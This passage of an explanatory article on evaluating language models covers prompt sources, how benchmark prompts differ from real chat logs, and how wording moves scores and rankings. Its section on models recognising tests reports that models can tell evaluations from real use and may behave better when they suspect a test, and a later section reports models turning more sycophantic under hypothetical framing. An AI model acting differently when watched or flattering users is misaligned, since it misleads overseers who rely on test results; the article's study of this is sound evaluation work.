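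The 12-point gap on RTE is harder to explain away, though layout may account for part of it. Orlanski ranked the 95 prompts from best to worst on each dataset, and those that included the answer choices had a median rank of about 33, compared with 52 for those that didn't. Prompts that set out the choices as a lettered list did even better, with a median rank of 22. The prompts for mathematics problems had such a list, but the RTE prompts did not. Bach and colleagues had also noticed that listing the answers helped, so the advantage probably isn't specific to one small model.

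Even a clear instruction can lower a model's score. In HellaSwag, a model must choose the most plausible ending for a passage, and the contributors had written prompts that explained this. With these prompts, T0's median score was 33.7%. When the researchers removed the instructions and left just the passage to continue, the median rose to 57.9%.

People can judge whether another person would understand a prompt, but they are much worse at predicting how a given model will respond to it. PromptSource's review process didn't require them to. If "reasonable" means "likely to get the best out of this model", human judgement was a poor guide for these models. But if it means "something a sensible person might write", the failures don't count against the prompts, because a user who asks BLOOM a plain question and gets English back has still learned how BLOOM behaves.

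These results rule out choosing one reasonable prompt and treating its score as typical. One translation prompt scored almost three times as high as another, which nobody would have guessed from reading them. Newer models follow plain requests far better than T0 or BLOOM did, so a prompt that makes sense to a person is now less likely to fail completely, but an evaluator still can't tell from reading two sensible prompts which one will score higher.

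### Who writes the prompts now?

Most evaluators today use the templates that come with an evaluation harness rather than a library like PromptSource. The harness's developers or the benchmark's authors write these templates, mainly for researchers who want to compare models and reproduce each other's results. Biderman and colleagues, who develop one popular harness, say that much of what people know about evaluation is tacit or folk knowledge. A lot of this knowledge ends up in the templates. For example, a template may have particular line breaks because somebody found in 2021 that a base model needed them.

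A harness usually has one main template for each benchmark, which makes scores comparable but doesn't show how models handle other wordings. The template also tends to suit the models and grading rules in use when it was written. Because the templates are public, developers can run them throughout training and notice when a model handles them badly, but they have less reason to look for the same problem with wordings that no harness contains.

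Companies that sell access to models publish prompt guides and example prompts. They write and select these prompts to help customers get good results from their own models, so the prompts tend to produce scores closer to the best case than to a typical one. The prompts may also rely on traits of one model family, such as working better with a certain kind of markup, so using them to evaluate a competitor's model could put that model at a disadvantage.

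Users also share prompts in public libraries. These offer more variety than a company's guide, but people rarely post prompts that failed. Some of the advice is also out of date. Role-play openings are still common in these libraries, although OpenAI dismissed them as a carryover from older models in its notes to *simple-evals*. An evaluator who wants realistic prompts still has reason to include them as long as people write them.

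Evaluators can also find prompts in software, because programmers write them into applications and anyone can search public code. These prompts were written to get a job done, so they are better evidence of how models are used than anything written for a benchmark. They are often long, with detailed instructions about the output format, because another part of the program has to read the answer. But public code contains many demonstrations and abandoned experiments, while companies usually keep the prompts in their products private. Hundreds of projects can also copy the same prompt from one tutorial, and the evaluator has to decide whether to count it once or hundreds of times. Prompts from software are also weak evidence of how people type into a chat window.

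### Letting a model write them

The easiest way to get many prompts is to have a language model write them. *PromptSuite* (Habba, Dahan and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that generates prompt variations for almost any dataset. It splits a prompt into the instruction, the layout, the solved examples and the test question, and the evaluator chooses which of these to vary. A language model rewrites the instruction, while fixed rules make surface changes such as extra spaces, different punctuation and typing errors ("aplpe" for "apple"). The tool can also swap or reorder the solved examples, or surround the question with related text that shouldn't change the answer.

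The tool can vary one part of a prompt at a time, so an evaluator can see which parts a model is sensitive to. Changing the solved examples made a large difference to Llama-3.3-70B on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, but almost none on the other two datasets in this comparison.

Two people checked 100 of the rewritten instructions and found that 96 kept their original meaning. One of the others replaced "sentiment" with "emotional tone", and some dropped an opening that described the model as an expert. This error rate is low, but a benchmark that uses 25 paraphrases will on average include one that changes the task slightly. Evaluators should therefore read the lowest-scoring paraphrase before attributing its score to the model.

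Habba and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond ranged from 20% to 50% across prompt variations, but they used only 50 questions and up to 25 variations. If the model had an independent 35% chance of answering each question correctly under each wording, the standard error of each score would be 6.7 percentage points, and the best and worst of 25 scores would differ by about 26 points on average. So the 30-point range could come largely from unstable answers to hard questions, and it doesn't show that some wordings are much better than others.

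This source is biased because the tool paraphrases a single instruction, such as a polite request to answer the following questions, and the paraphrases keep its assumptions about what a prompt contains. If the original gives no background and doesn't say why somebody wants the answer, the paraphrases probably won't either. They may also share the smooth style of the model that wrote them. Habba and colleagues chose their paraphrasing method partly because earlier work had shown that it exposes sensitivity. That helps to find weaknesses, but prompts chosen to make scores vary aren't a sample of what users write.

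Combining sources helps, because researchers' templates, prompts from applications and machine paraphrases are unlikely to share the same faults. But it doesn't supply the frequencies *q(p)* needed to compute a typical score. PromptSource lists each prompt once, and PromptSuite produces as many versions as the evaluator requests. An average over either gives every prompt equal weight, so the Quora administrator prompt counts as much as a plain yes-or-no question. To weight prompts by how often people use them, an evaluator needs records of what people send to models, such as logs of real conversations.

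## How closely do benchmark prompts resemble real use?

Outside the AI companies, researchers who want to know what people send to chatbots rely mostly on two public collections. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to have their chats published, and collected about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains another million from a website that served 25 models. One part of the site, Chatbot Arena, lets visitors vote on which of two models' answers to the same prompt is better.

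Zhao and colleagues compared the two collections:

| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a user's message | 296 tokens | 70 tokens |
| Average number of exchanges | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Share in English | 53% | 78% |

A typical benchmark item is a single message that contains everything the model needs. Messages in chat logs are much less uniform. In WildChat, the average message length is 296 tokens and the standard deviation is 1,609, so a few people pasted in very long texts and most messages were probably far shorter than the average. About 41% of the conversations went past the first exchange.

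Many of the messages are also messy. One WildChat user asked for a "ceer model paragraph" without giving a subject. Another typed a fragment, with no question, about buying a junkyard car that hadn't run since 1975. Some people mixed Chinese and English in one sentence. One person asked whether it is wrong to feel depressed, then asked for web page code in the next message.

The topics people bring to a language model depend heavily on the product. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations. Programming accounted for only 4.2% of messages, as Gizmodo reported, and 73% of use in June 2025 was unrelated to work. Tutoring alone made up about 10% of messages, according to a United Nations University summary. On Anthropic's Claude, by contrast, coding was the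 most common use in February 2026, at 35%, The Decoder reported.

*Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) points out that most public benchmarks test code, mathematics and factual recall, and that few cover tasks such as adjusting the tone of a text or summarising a policy.

How much people go back and forth with a model also varies, even for the same task. In its June report on Claude usage, Anthropic (2026) found that the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds. In Claude Code, its coding agent, the median session that produced one contained a single human prompt. A one-message writing test therefore imitates these Claude Code sessions fairly well but the chats poorly.

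### What coding requests leave out

Programming offers the most direct comparison between benchmark items and real requests. In the SWE-bench family of benchmarks, an agent has to fix a bug or add a feature in existing software. The prompt is a GitHub issue, a report that programmers write for each other. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,229 of these issues with 718 requests that developers typed at the start of sessions with coding agents.

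About 88% of the real requests did little more than state the problem, for example that something crashes on empty input. Only 7% of the benchmark items contained so little. The others added details such as the behaviour the author wanted, steps to reproduce the fault, or the software versions involved. 87% of the real requests were casual in tone, while 94% of the benchmark items were formal.

Kim and colleagues then used a language model to rewrite 381 benchmark tasks to match the real requests in content and tone, and ran seven models on both versions. Every model solved fewer of the rewritten tasks. The drop ranged from 4 to 8 percentage points and averaged 6.4. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, but it led Qwen3.7 Plus by only half a point, which is smaller than the variation between runs for either model.

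Casual wording explained little of the drop. When the rewritten request kept all the information, four models' scores on bug fixes did not change on average, and their scores on feature requests fell by a statistically insignificant 1.8 points. Leaving out the desired behaviour lowered scores on bug fixes by 8 points, while leaving out the reproduction steps and the software environment made no measurable difference. An evaluator who makes the wording of benchmark prompts casual but keeps all their content would therefore miss most of the drop.

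Some of the drop may come from the grading. The benchmark runs the same tests whichever request the agent received, so an agent can write a sensible solution and still fail because the request never mentioned what the tests check. A user who wanted the tested behaviour would be disappointed too, but a human programmer might have asked first, and the agents in this experiment couldn't. Kim and colleagues also did not test the strongest coding models of the time, which may be better at working out what a user wants.

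### Turning logs into benchmarks

Evaluators can also start from real prompts. A log of a million conversations is too large and uneven to use in full, so they have to select prompts from it.

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard from 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. They removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts, then sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities, including domain knowledge, complexity, creativity and a specific, unambiguous request. They discarded prompts with fewer than six of these qualities and topics with low average scores, then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics. An LLM judge grades a model by comparing the model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, once in each order.

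*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) keeps more of the original variety. Lin and colleagues started from WildChat and removed messages under 10 or over 3,000 tokens, conversations of more than five turns, toxic content and anything not in English. They kept only the last conversation from each device so that heavy users would not dominate. Three models then rated the difficulty of each task, and Lin and colleagues dropped those that all three rated easy. They drew 1,500 of the remaining tasks in roughly the same mix of categories as the original log, and human reviewers cut these to 1,024. Each task comes with any earlier turns of its conversation and a checklist of five to ten questions for the judge.

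These filters change what the benchmark measures. By Lin and colleagues' count, coding and debugging make up over 57% of Arena-Hard, compared with 4.2% of ChatGPT messages. Arena-Hard's low-scoring topics included advice on flirting by text message. The average query is 406 characters long in Arena-Hard and 979 in WildBench, compared with 165 in AlpacaEval, an older benchmark with many simple questions. Arena-Hard and WildBench, which both draw on chat logs, exclude non-English conversations, which make up nearly half of WildChat. Arena-Hard's rule against ambiguity also removes vague requests, a source of difficulty in real use that textbook problems lack.

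Filtering for difficulty removes requests that every model answers well, which can't help rank the models. Li and colleagues tested whether filtering helps by applying their method to WildChat and comparing 250 selected prompts with 250 random ones. The ranking from the selected prompts had a rank correlation of 0.915 with Chatbot Arena's ranking from human votes, compared with 0.455 for the ranking from the random prompts.

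The random prompts still separated 76% of model pairs with confidence, so noise probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement, and the case for filtering may be weaker than it looks. The LLM judge may handle ordinary requests badly. Or the models may really rank differently on ordinary requests, in which case the random prompts measured something that the selected ones missed. The comparison is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

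Even when filtering out easy requests preserves the order of the models, it exaggerates the gap between them. Suppose that 70% of requests are easy and two models each handle 98% of those well. On the hard 30%, one succeeds 70% of the time and the other 50%. A benchmark of hard requests shows a gap of 20 points, but over all requests the success rates are 89.6% and 83.6%, a gap of six points. A developer who wants to see progress needs the gap on hard requests, while someone deciding whether to pay more for the better model needs the gap over all requests.

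Newer benchmarks include some of the kinds of prompts that early filters removed. *Prosa* (2026) uses real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, and the benchmark in *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026) covers nine languages and open-ended tasks such as planning and advice. Queries in the second benchmark average about 366 tokens, even longer than WildChat's, so it probably still has too few short requests.

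### Supplying the missing context

One WildChat user asked why it is important to preserve "africa's national rainforest". A good answer for a ten-year-old would be a bad one for a student of environmental policy, and graders can't tell from the message who is asking. Two careful graders could disagree about the same answer because they imagined different users.

Malaviya and colleagues, in *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), found many such underspecified queries in existing evaluation datasets. They propose adding context to each query as follow-up questions and answers. For the rainforest question, these might state the reader's age, the purpose of the text and the desired length, so that the model and the grader have the same information about what the user needs. With context, evaluators relied less on surface features of an answer, and comparisons between models sometimes had different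 results. The method also helped expose assumptions in the models' default answers, because evaluators can check which kind of user those answers suit best.

A query with context attached is no longer what the user typed. It tests whether a model can adapt to a known user, while the bare query tests whether the model guesses, covers several possibilities or asks when it lacks that context. A model could be good at one and bad at the other, so an evaluator can run both versions and report them separately, as Kim and colleagues later did for code. Their results also suggest which missing details are worth asking about, since some made a large difference and others made none.

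Earlier turns of a conversation also supply context, which a benchmark omits if it uses only the last message. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) recommends labelling such tests as evaluations of the final message, not the conversation. It also warns that shortening the history can change what an answer recommends without changing its judged quality. WildBench includes the history, but it is fixed, so a model has to continue a conversation in which another model gave the earlier answers. A model that would have asked a useful question in the first turn gets no credit for it.

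### When the model recognises the test

A model that recognises a mathematics question as a benchmark item still has to solve it, but tests of behaviour are easier to distort. If a model can tell a test of whether it flatters users, hides its mistakes or helps with fraud from a real conversation, it may behave better than it would with a real user, and a good result would be misleading.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 datasets and asked models to rate how likely each was to be a test. They scored the ratings by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen test is rated higher than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.83, and human judges reached 0.92.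 Both models and people did better on agent transcripts than on chats.

Asking a model whether it is being tested suggests the possibility to it, so these figures don't show how often a model would suspect a test unprompted. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report released with the model, gives some evidence on unprompted suspicion. In an automated audit, the model said it suspected a test in about 13% of transcripts. This count excludes any suspicion the model did not express. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal signals linked to the suspicion, the model behaved worse in some tests, which suggests that recognising a test can affect the result. Both measurements concern models from 2025, and current models may well be better at recognising tests.

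Lettered options and strict instructions about the answer format are obvious clues that a prompt is a test. Perfect grammar and complete information are subtler ones. To make prompts more natural, evaluators can start with real messages and edit them as little as possible. They can also have a model rewrite test prompts in the style of real ones, as Kim and colleagues did, with two people checking a sample for realism and changes of meaning. *A Scalable Benchmark for Repository-Oriented Long-Horizon Conversational Context Management* (2026) describes a simulated user whose questions are written by a model that sees similar real questions, and reports that this made the simulated questions more realistic.

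One way to check the result is to have an LLM judge read two conversations and pick the one whose user sounds more like a real person, ignoring length and the assistant's replies, as *MirrorBench* (2026) does. This catches stilted wording but can miss implausible scenarios. A stricter check would be to mix the test prompts with real ones and ask the model under evaluation to tell them apart. If its AUC stays close to 0.5 (chance level), it has no obvious way to do so.

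Prompts copied from a public log aren't necessarily realistic either. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M as evaluation sessions in which users probe and compare models, so a model would be correct to classify some of those prompts as tests.

### Objections to realistic prompts

Most real conversations are private. Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that a handful of labs hold most of the data and that public datasets lean towards casual use. It describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed studies, Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analysed aggregate results. OpenAI publishes regular usage statistics, though its *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out business accounts and the company's coding agent.

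Statistics like these contain no prompts to run, but an evaluator can sort prompts from a public log by topic and weight each topic by its published share. This supplies part of the frequencies *q(p)* in the typical score. The wording within each topic would still come from whoever happened to use the public service.

WildChat's users are unusual. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared an enlarged version of WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. Among the least active users, programming made up 14.5% of conversations in WildChat and 5.1% in Copilot, while creative writing made up 21.6% in WildChat and 3.5% in Copilot. WildChat's mix of tasks and topics was closest to that of Copilot's heaviest users. Its later months also contain bursts of near-identical prompts for jobs such as translation, which seem more likely to come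 from software than from people chatting. Zhao and colleagues had warned that the data might be skewed, because they hosted the service on a site for programmers and links to it spread on Reddit.

The comparison with Copilot is a good reason not to treat WildChat as a sample of the public, even though Copilot is not a neutral standard. Microsoft attached it to a search engine, and around half of its conversations or more were simple lookups. Lin and colleagues took one WildChat conversation per device, which limits the influence of heavy users but does not correct for who came to the site.

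Logs also go out of date. The share of lookups on Copilot fell from 62% to 49% within six months in 2024. Hicke and Tomlinson found that this shift came mainly from new users who behaved differently, while individual users barely changed their habits. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that 7.8% of ChatGPT messages involved images or other media by the second quarter of 2026, a kind of use that text logs from 2023 can't represent.

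Evaluators can refresh their prompts, but then scores from different years are no longer comparable. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a compromise that keeps about 65% of the test set fixed and replaces the rest as the subject changes. The test set combines real prompts with expert-written ones for rare situations and synthetic ones to fill gaps. The evaluators keep it secret so that developers can't tune their models to it, but this secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how realistic the prompts are.

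Natural prompts are harder to grade, because a request for help with a difficult email has no answer key. Checklists partly solve this problem. One WildBench user wanted a poetic essay on the G20 summit with more than 1,200 words and references to ancient Indian history, and a judge can check each of these requirements separately. *Prosa* likewise uses pass-or-fail criteria instead of one overall mark. Checklists work best when users spell out what they want. If a request is vague, whoever writes the checklist has to guess what the user wanted, and the score depends partly on that guess.

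Some evaluators deliberately use unrealistic prompts to isolate one ability. If a model fails a rambling request for help with a spreadsheet, the cause could be the arithmetic, the user's spelling or missing context, whereas a plain sum tests only the arithmetic. This is a sound reason to use controlled prompts to test specific abilities, but it doesn't justify using the scores to predict how well the model will serve ordinary users.

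Evaluators can write several versions of each task, changing one feature at a time. Kim and colleagues used this method to separate the effect of casual wording from that of missing information. The method needs source material with plenty of detail to remove. Only 403 of the 1,229 benchmark problems Kim and colleagues used contained every type of information they wanted to vary.

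## How far does wording alone move scores and rankings?

Research on prompt sensitivity measures how much a score changes when the prompt changes but the task doesn't. This is a narrower question than how missing information affects performance, since leaving information out of a request makes a task harder for anyone.

### The 2023 format search

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of few-shot prompts. They kept the instruction, the solved examples and their order fixed, and wrote rules that generate layouts a reasonable person might choose, such as "Passage: … || Answer: …". The rules can put "Passage" in capitals, replace the colon or the double bar, or label options with Roman numerals instead of letters.

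Running every layout on every question would take too much computation, so the program FormatSpread tests a small batch of questions at a time. It chooses the next layout at random, favouring those that seem likely to score highest given the results so far. Halfway through its budget, it switches to searching for the lowest-scoring layout. The spread is the difference between the highest and lowest scores.

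Across 53 tasks, with ten random prompt layouts for each, the median gap between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. With GPT-3.5 and 320 layouts, the median gap was 6.4 points and the largest was 56. Larger models, more solved examples and instruction tuning did not eliminate these gaps.

Chance probably accounts for part of the median gap. If a model's true accuracy were 70% under each of ten layouts, and it answered 1,000 questions independently under each, its best and worst scores would still differ by about 4.5 points on average. The layouts here shared the same questions, so chance contributed less than that, and it can't explain gaps of 50 or 70 points.

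The layout could also change which model came out ahead. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least two points under one layout, there was a 14% chance that another layout would reverse the order by at least two points. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant. Sclar and colleagues also found that a layout that worked well for one model often didn't work well for another, so an evaluator can't solve the problem by using one good layout for every model.

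### Four ways to change a question

Those models are long obsolete. For a more recent test, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, ran Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The work came out of Meta in March 2026, with a revised version in October. It takes six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA, and alters the questions in four ways:

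- word-level changes, such as typing errors, missing function words ("of", "the"), split or merged words, and extra spaces
- padding, which puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the text
- added context, such as a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase
- paraphrases by GPT-4o, with different vocabulary, different sentence structure or a free rewrite

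The researchers count a change as preserving the meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to find it. They checked the four riskiest changes (typing errors, missing function words, split words and merged words) on 2,400 altered questions. An LLM judge passed all but five (99.8%). In some of the failures, the change broke up a phrase such as "greater than" or removed a word that connected two quantities. Three human experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with the judge 94% of the time.

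This is a modest standard, because a question can keep its answer and still become much harder to read. By default, each word has a 50% chance of being selected for typing errors, and few people make that many.

The table shows the largest loss of accuracy in each group, in percentage points, averaged over the six benchmarks with no solved examples:

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
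|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each number is the worst result in its group, so a typical change has a smaller effect. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points when the program inserted runs of up to ten spaces at random places in the text, which no user would do. It lost 4.3 points from typing errors and only 0.2 from spaces around punctuation. The average loss over all six word-level changes was 3.2 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.5 for GPT-5.

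Of the four, paraphrases are closest to two people asking the same question in their own words. They hardly changed most of these models' scores, and they slightly raised Llama 3.1 8B's. Romanou and colleagues point out that this may make the models look more robust than they are, because GPT-4o could have made the questions easier by putting them into more standard language. Paraphrases written by a range of people might lower scores more.

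GPT-5 is the exception. It lost 3.5 to 5.7 points with almost every change except padding and the two most damaging word-level changes, which lowered its score more. Spaces around punctuation lowered its score nearly as much as a persona or a complete rewrite. How hard each version is to read doesn't easily explain why such different changes caused such similar losses. GPT-5 may have learned the exact text of some questions in training, or something else may have differed between the runs. The 95% interval for the loss from its worst paraphrase is also wide, from 0.7 to 12.4 points, because the estimate rests on only six benchmarks.

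A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. A case counts even if only two neighbouring models swap places over a tenth of a point. Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 1 for identical rankings, better shows how much the rankings changed. With six models, one swap between neighbours lowers it to 0.94 and two separate swaps lower it to 0.89. Paraphrases gave averages of 0.84 to 0.89, so they typically changed the ranking about as much as two or three such swaps.

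Padding affected rankings more, with correlations of 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks. Qwen3-8B led the smaller Qwen3-4B by 2.8 points on average without padding, but trailed it by 6.5 with quotation marks around the text. An evaluator could easily add such marks by accident, for instance by putting each question in quotes.

The word-level changes lowered scores far more on HumanEval, the programming benchmark, where Qwen3-32B fell from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model copied the broken words from the prompt into its program, which then wouldn't run. This drop is a poor measure of sensitivity to wording, since the exact spelling of a name is part of the task when the output is code.

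### Splitting the variance

A change of wording can affect individual answers without affecting the total score. To measure this, Romanou and colleagues record a 1 for every right answer and a 0 for every wrong one, for each question under each version of the prompt. They then split the variance of these numbers into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big)}_{\text{item difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]}_{\text{prompt effect}}$$

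Here *Y* is the result, *D* the question and *P* the version of the prompt. The first part is the variance, across questions, of each question's average result over all the versions. It is large if the model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong. The second part is the variance of the results within each question, averaged over the questions. It is large if the same question goes from right to wrong when the prompt changes.

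Here is an invented example with four questions and four versions:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Average | Variance within question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Question 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Question 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Half of the results are 1, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The four question averages (1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0) have a variance of 0.125, which is due to item difficulty. The variances within the questions average (0 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0) / 4 = 0.125, which is the prompt effect. The prompt therefore accounts for 50% of the variance, even though the model scores exactly 50% under every version.

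The prompt's share was about half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. This share describes how stable the individual answers are. As the example shows, it doesn't mean that half of a model's score depends on the wording. Changes in individual answers matter to a user with one question, but they can cancel out over a whole benchmark.

The share was above half on MMLU and GPQA. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models now know these subjects about equally well, so the remaining differences between them are mostly in robustness. On GPQA, the cause may also be unstable answers to hard questions, as in the PromptSuite test. If a model guessed independently on every question and under every version, almost all of the variance would count as a prompt effect.

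The share also depends on which prompt changes the researchers include, since harsher ones would raise it. They ran each version only once, so the prompt effect includes any change that would have happened if they had rerun the same prompt. They therefore describe the effect as an upper bound.

### Why a study needs identical repeats

A model may give different answers when asked the same question twice in the same words. This often happens even with the temperature set to zero, which should prevent it. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites several studies in which models accessed through a company's servers varied their output even in settings that people expected to be deterministic.

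This can make wording seem important when it isn't. Take a model that answers yes to some question 90% of the time, whatever the wording. If you ask in three different ways, the chance that the three answers don't all match is

$$1 - (0.9^3 + 0.1^3) = 0.27$$

so a researcher would report that wording changed the answer to 27% of such questions. With five wordings, the figure rises to 41%. Wording has no effect in either case. To find out how much of an observed change is due to the wording, the researcher has to send one identical prompt as many times as there are wordings, and compare.

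In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, whether they agreed with 200 statements that contain social stereotypes, yes or no. They worded the question five ways, such as "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?", all at temperature zero. Across the five wordings, models changed their answer at least once on 17.1% of the statements.

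For the control, the researchers sent an identical prompt three times for each of 40 statements per model. The answers changed in 6.3% of cases. With three different wordings, they changed in 10.5%, averaged over every set of three from the five wordings. Repeating the same prompt therefore changed roughly 60% as many answers as varying the wording did, and the extra effect of wording was about four percentage points.

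Even this difference is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 7.5 points if you treat every pair of a model and a statement as independent, but it includes zero if you account for having only eight models and 40 statements. For some models, repeating the identical prompt produced more changes than rewording it.

A model's total score, the share of stereotypes it agreed with, varied across the five wordings by 5 points for GPT-OSS 20B and by 14 points for LLaMA-3 70B, with the others in between. Two identical calls disagreed on about 4% of statements on average. If those disagreements went equally often in each direction, the scores from five identical runs over 200 statements would have a range of only two or three points. A new wording therefore seems to push many answers in the same direction, on top of the random changes, so total scores move more than the control for individual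 answers might suggest.

Rankings were steadier than scores. Under four of the five wordings, the models ranked in nearly the same order as they did on all five combined (Kendall's tau of at least 0.93). The fifth, which asked the model to take the statement "as written", had a tau of 0.71, mainly because models in the middle changed places. Changing the kind of task had a larger effect. When Gan and colleagues turned the same statements into four kinds of test, such as choosing the more natural of two sentences, 9 of the 28 pairs of models changed order at least once.

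### Brackets and letters in visual questions

When researchers run a model on their own computers, they can usually switch off the randomness, so any change in the answer must come from the prompt. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, did this with seven models that answer questions about images. They made 48 formats by combining four kinds of label (A, a, 1 and I), four ways of marking the label, such as "A." and "(A)", and three ways of separating the options. They also rotated the options so a preference for the first or last position could not affect the result.

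On the A-OKVQA dataset, changing the format moved the model LLaVA-OV from second-last place to first, with a difference in accuracy of nearly 50 points. Results on the other datasets were less extreme. On two of the five, the same model stayed first under every format while the others changed places, and on another the whole ranking was fairly stable.

The study also traces part of the effect to how models split text into tokens. A model can answer "A" more easily if "A" appeared as a separate token in the question. Some tokenizers split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the letter never appears as its own token. Several models with such tokenizers did worse with these formats. Gemma-3, whose tokenizer always keeps the letter separate, had the smallest variation in the study.

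Here the wording and meaning of the question hadn't changed, and the model may have understood the image equally well each time. The result is therefore a strong argument against trusting one format, but we can learn little from it about how models handle two natural phrasings of a request.

### Tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy

Most of this evidence comes from questions with a right answer. There is much less evidence on how wording affects safety tests, which often measure behaviour instead, such as whether a model lies or flatters its user.

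In 2026 a small group of trainees in AI safety spent five days testing how much prompt wording alone affects results on 14 models. They looked at honesty, attempts to persuade the user and sycophancy, which is telling people what they want to hear. They used GPT-4o-mini to write 26 variations of their prompts, with changes ranging from formatting to tone. They sent each original prompt 20 times and each variation four times, then had LLM judges grade the answers.

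The researchers expected more capable models to be less sensitive to wording, and changes of tone to matter more than changes of format. The results were noisy and mostly inconsistent, and supported neither expectation. In the sycophancy test, nearly all the models' results varied more between wordings than between repeats of the original, which suggests that wording had a real effect. The evidence for an effect was less clear in the honesty and persuasion tests.

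Presenting the situation as hypothetical did have a consistent effect, making models more sycophantic. The effect was smaller in more capable models, but that trend came largely from a few weak Llama models. A hypothetical question is arguably a different question, so a person might answer it differently too.

The noise isn't surprising, because the project used only seven base prompts. Two of them tested honesty, so each variation produced eight answers per model, and a percentage based on eight answers has a standard error of up to 18 points. An experiment this small can't show whether wording has a large effect on honesty or none.

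A bigger test of a different behaviour found no statistically reliable shift in any of four models. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) examines which of two things a model would look after first, for example a watercolour painting or a healthy dog in a waterproof coat when it starts to rain. The researchers ran 262 paraphrases four times each on every model and compared the answers with those to the original prompts. The paraphrases had passed a strict check by two judges, though, and may have stayed closer to the originals than real users' wording would.

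### Do capability and reasoning reduce the effect?

A more accurate model should be less sensitive to wording because fewer of its answers can change between right and wrong. If it answers 99% of questions correctly under each of two wordings, at most 2% of the questions can change this way. At 75% accuracy, up to half can. Better prompts may also be less sensitive. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) reports, from 132,000 variations, that prompts with higher average scores were more stable under changes of style.

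This predicts that sensitivity will fall on tasks a model has mastered and remain on those that are hard for it. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found roughly this pattern. Their puzzles put people in a line ("Amy is in front of Bob") and ask whether one person is in front of another. A second version reverses some statements ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffles them. The answer stays the same, and evaluators can make the puzzle any length.

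With no reasoning, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to the original and reworded versions of a puzzle in 79.2% of pairs, averaged over puzzles with 4 to 1,024 people. Low reasoning effort raised this to 96.0% and high effort to 99.4%. But on puzzles with 2,048 people, agreement at high effort was only 67%, and the model got 94% of the original versions right but 65% of the reworded ones. The researchers also presented these longest puzzles differently, so length may not be the only cause.

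Accuracy alone would have hidden much of this instability in weaker models. GPT-5-mini got exactly one of the two versions right in about a third of the pairs, even though its accuracy was similar on the original versions (70%) and the reworded ones (72%). When Jiang and Zhai replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right", GPT-4.1 fell from 93% to 71%, while Qwen3.5-27B rose from 81% to 86% and overtook it.

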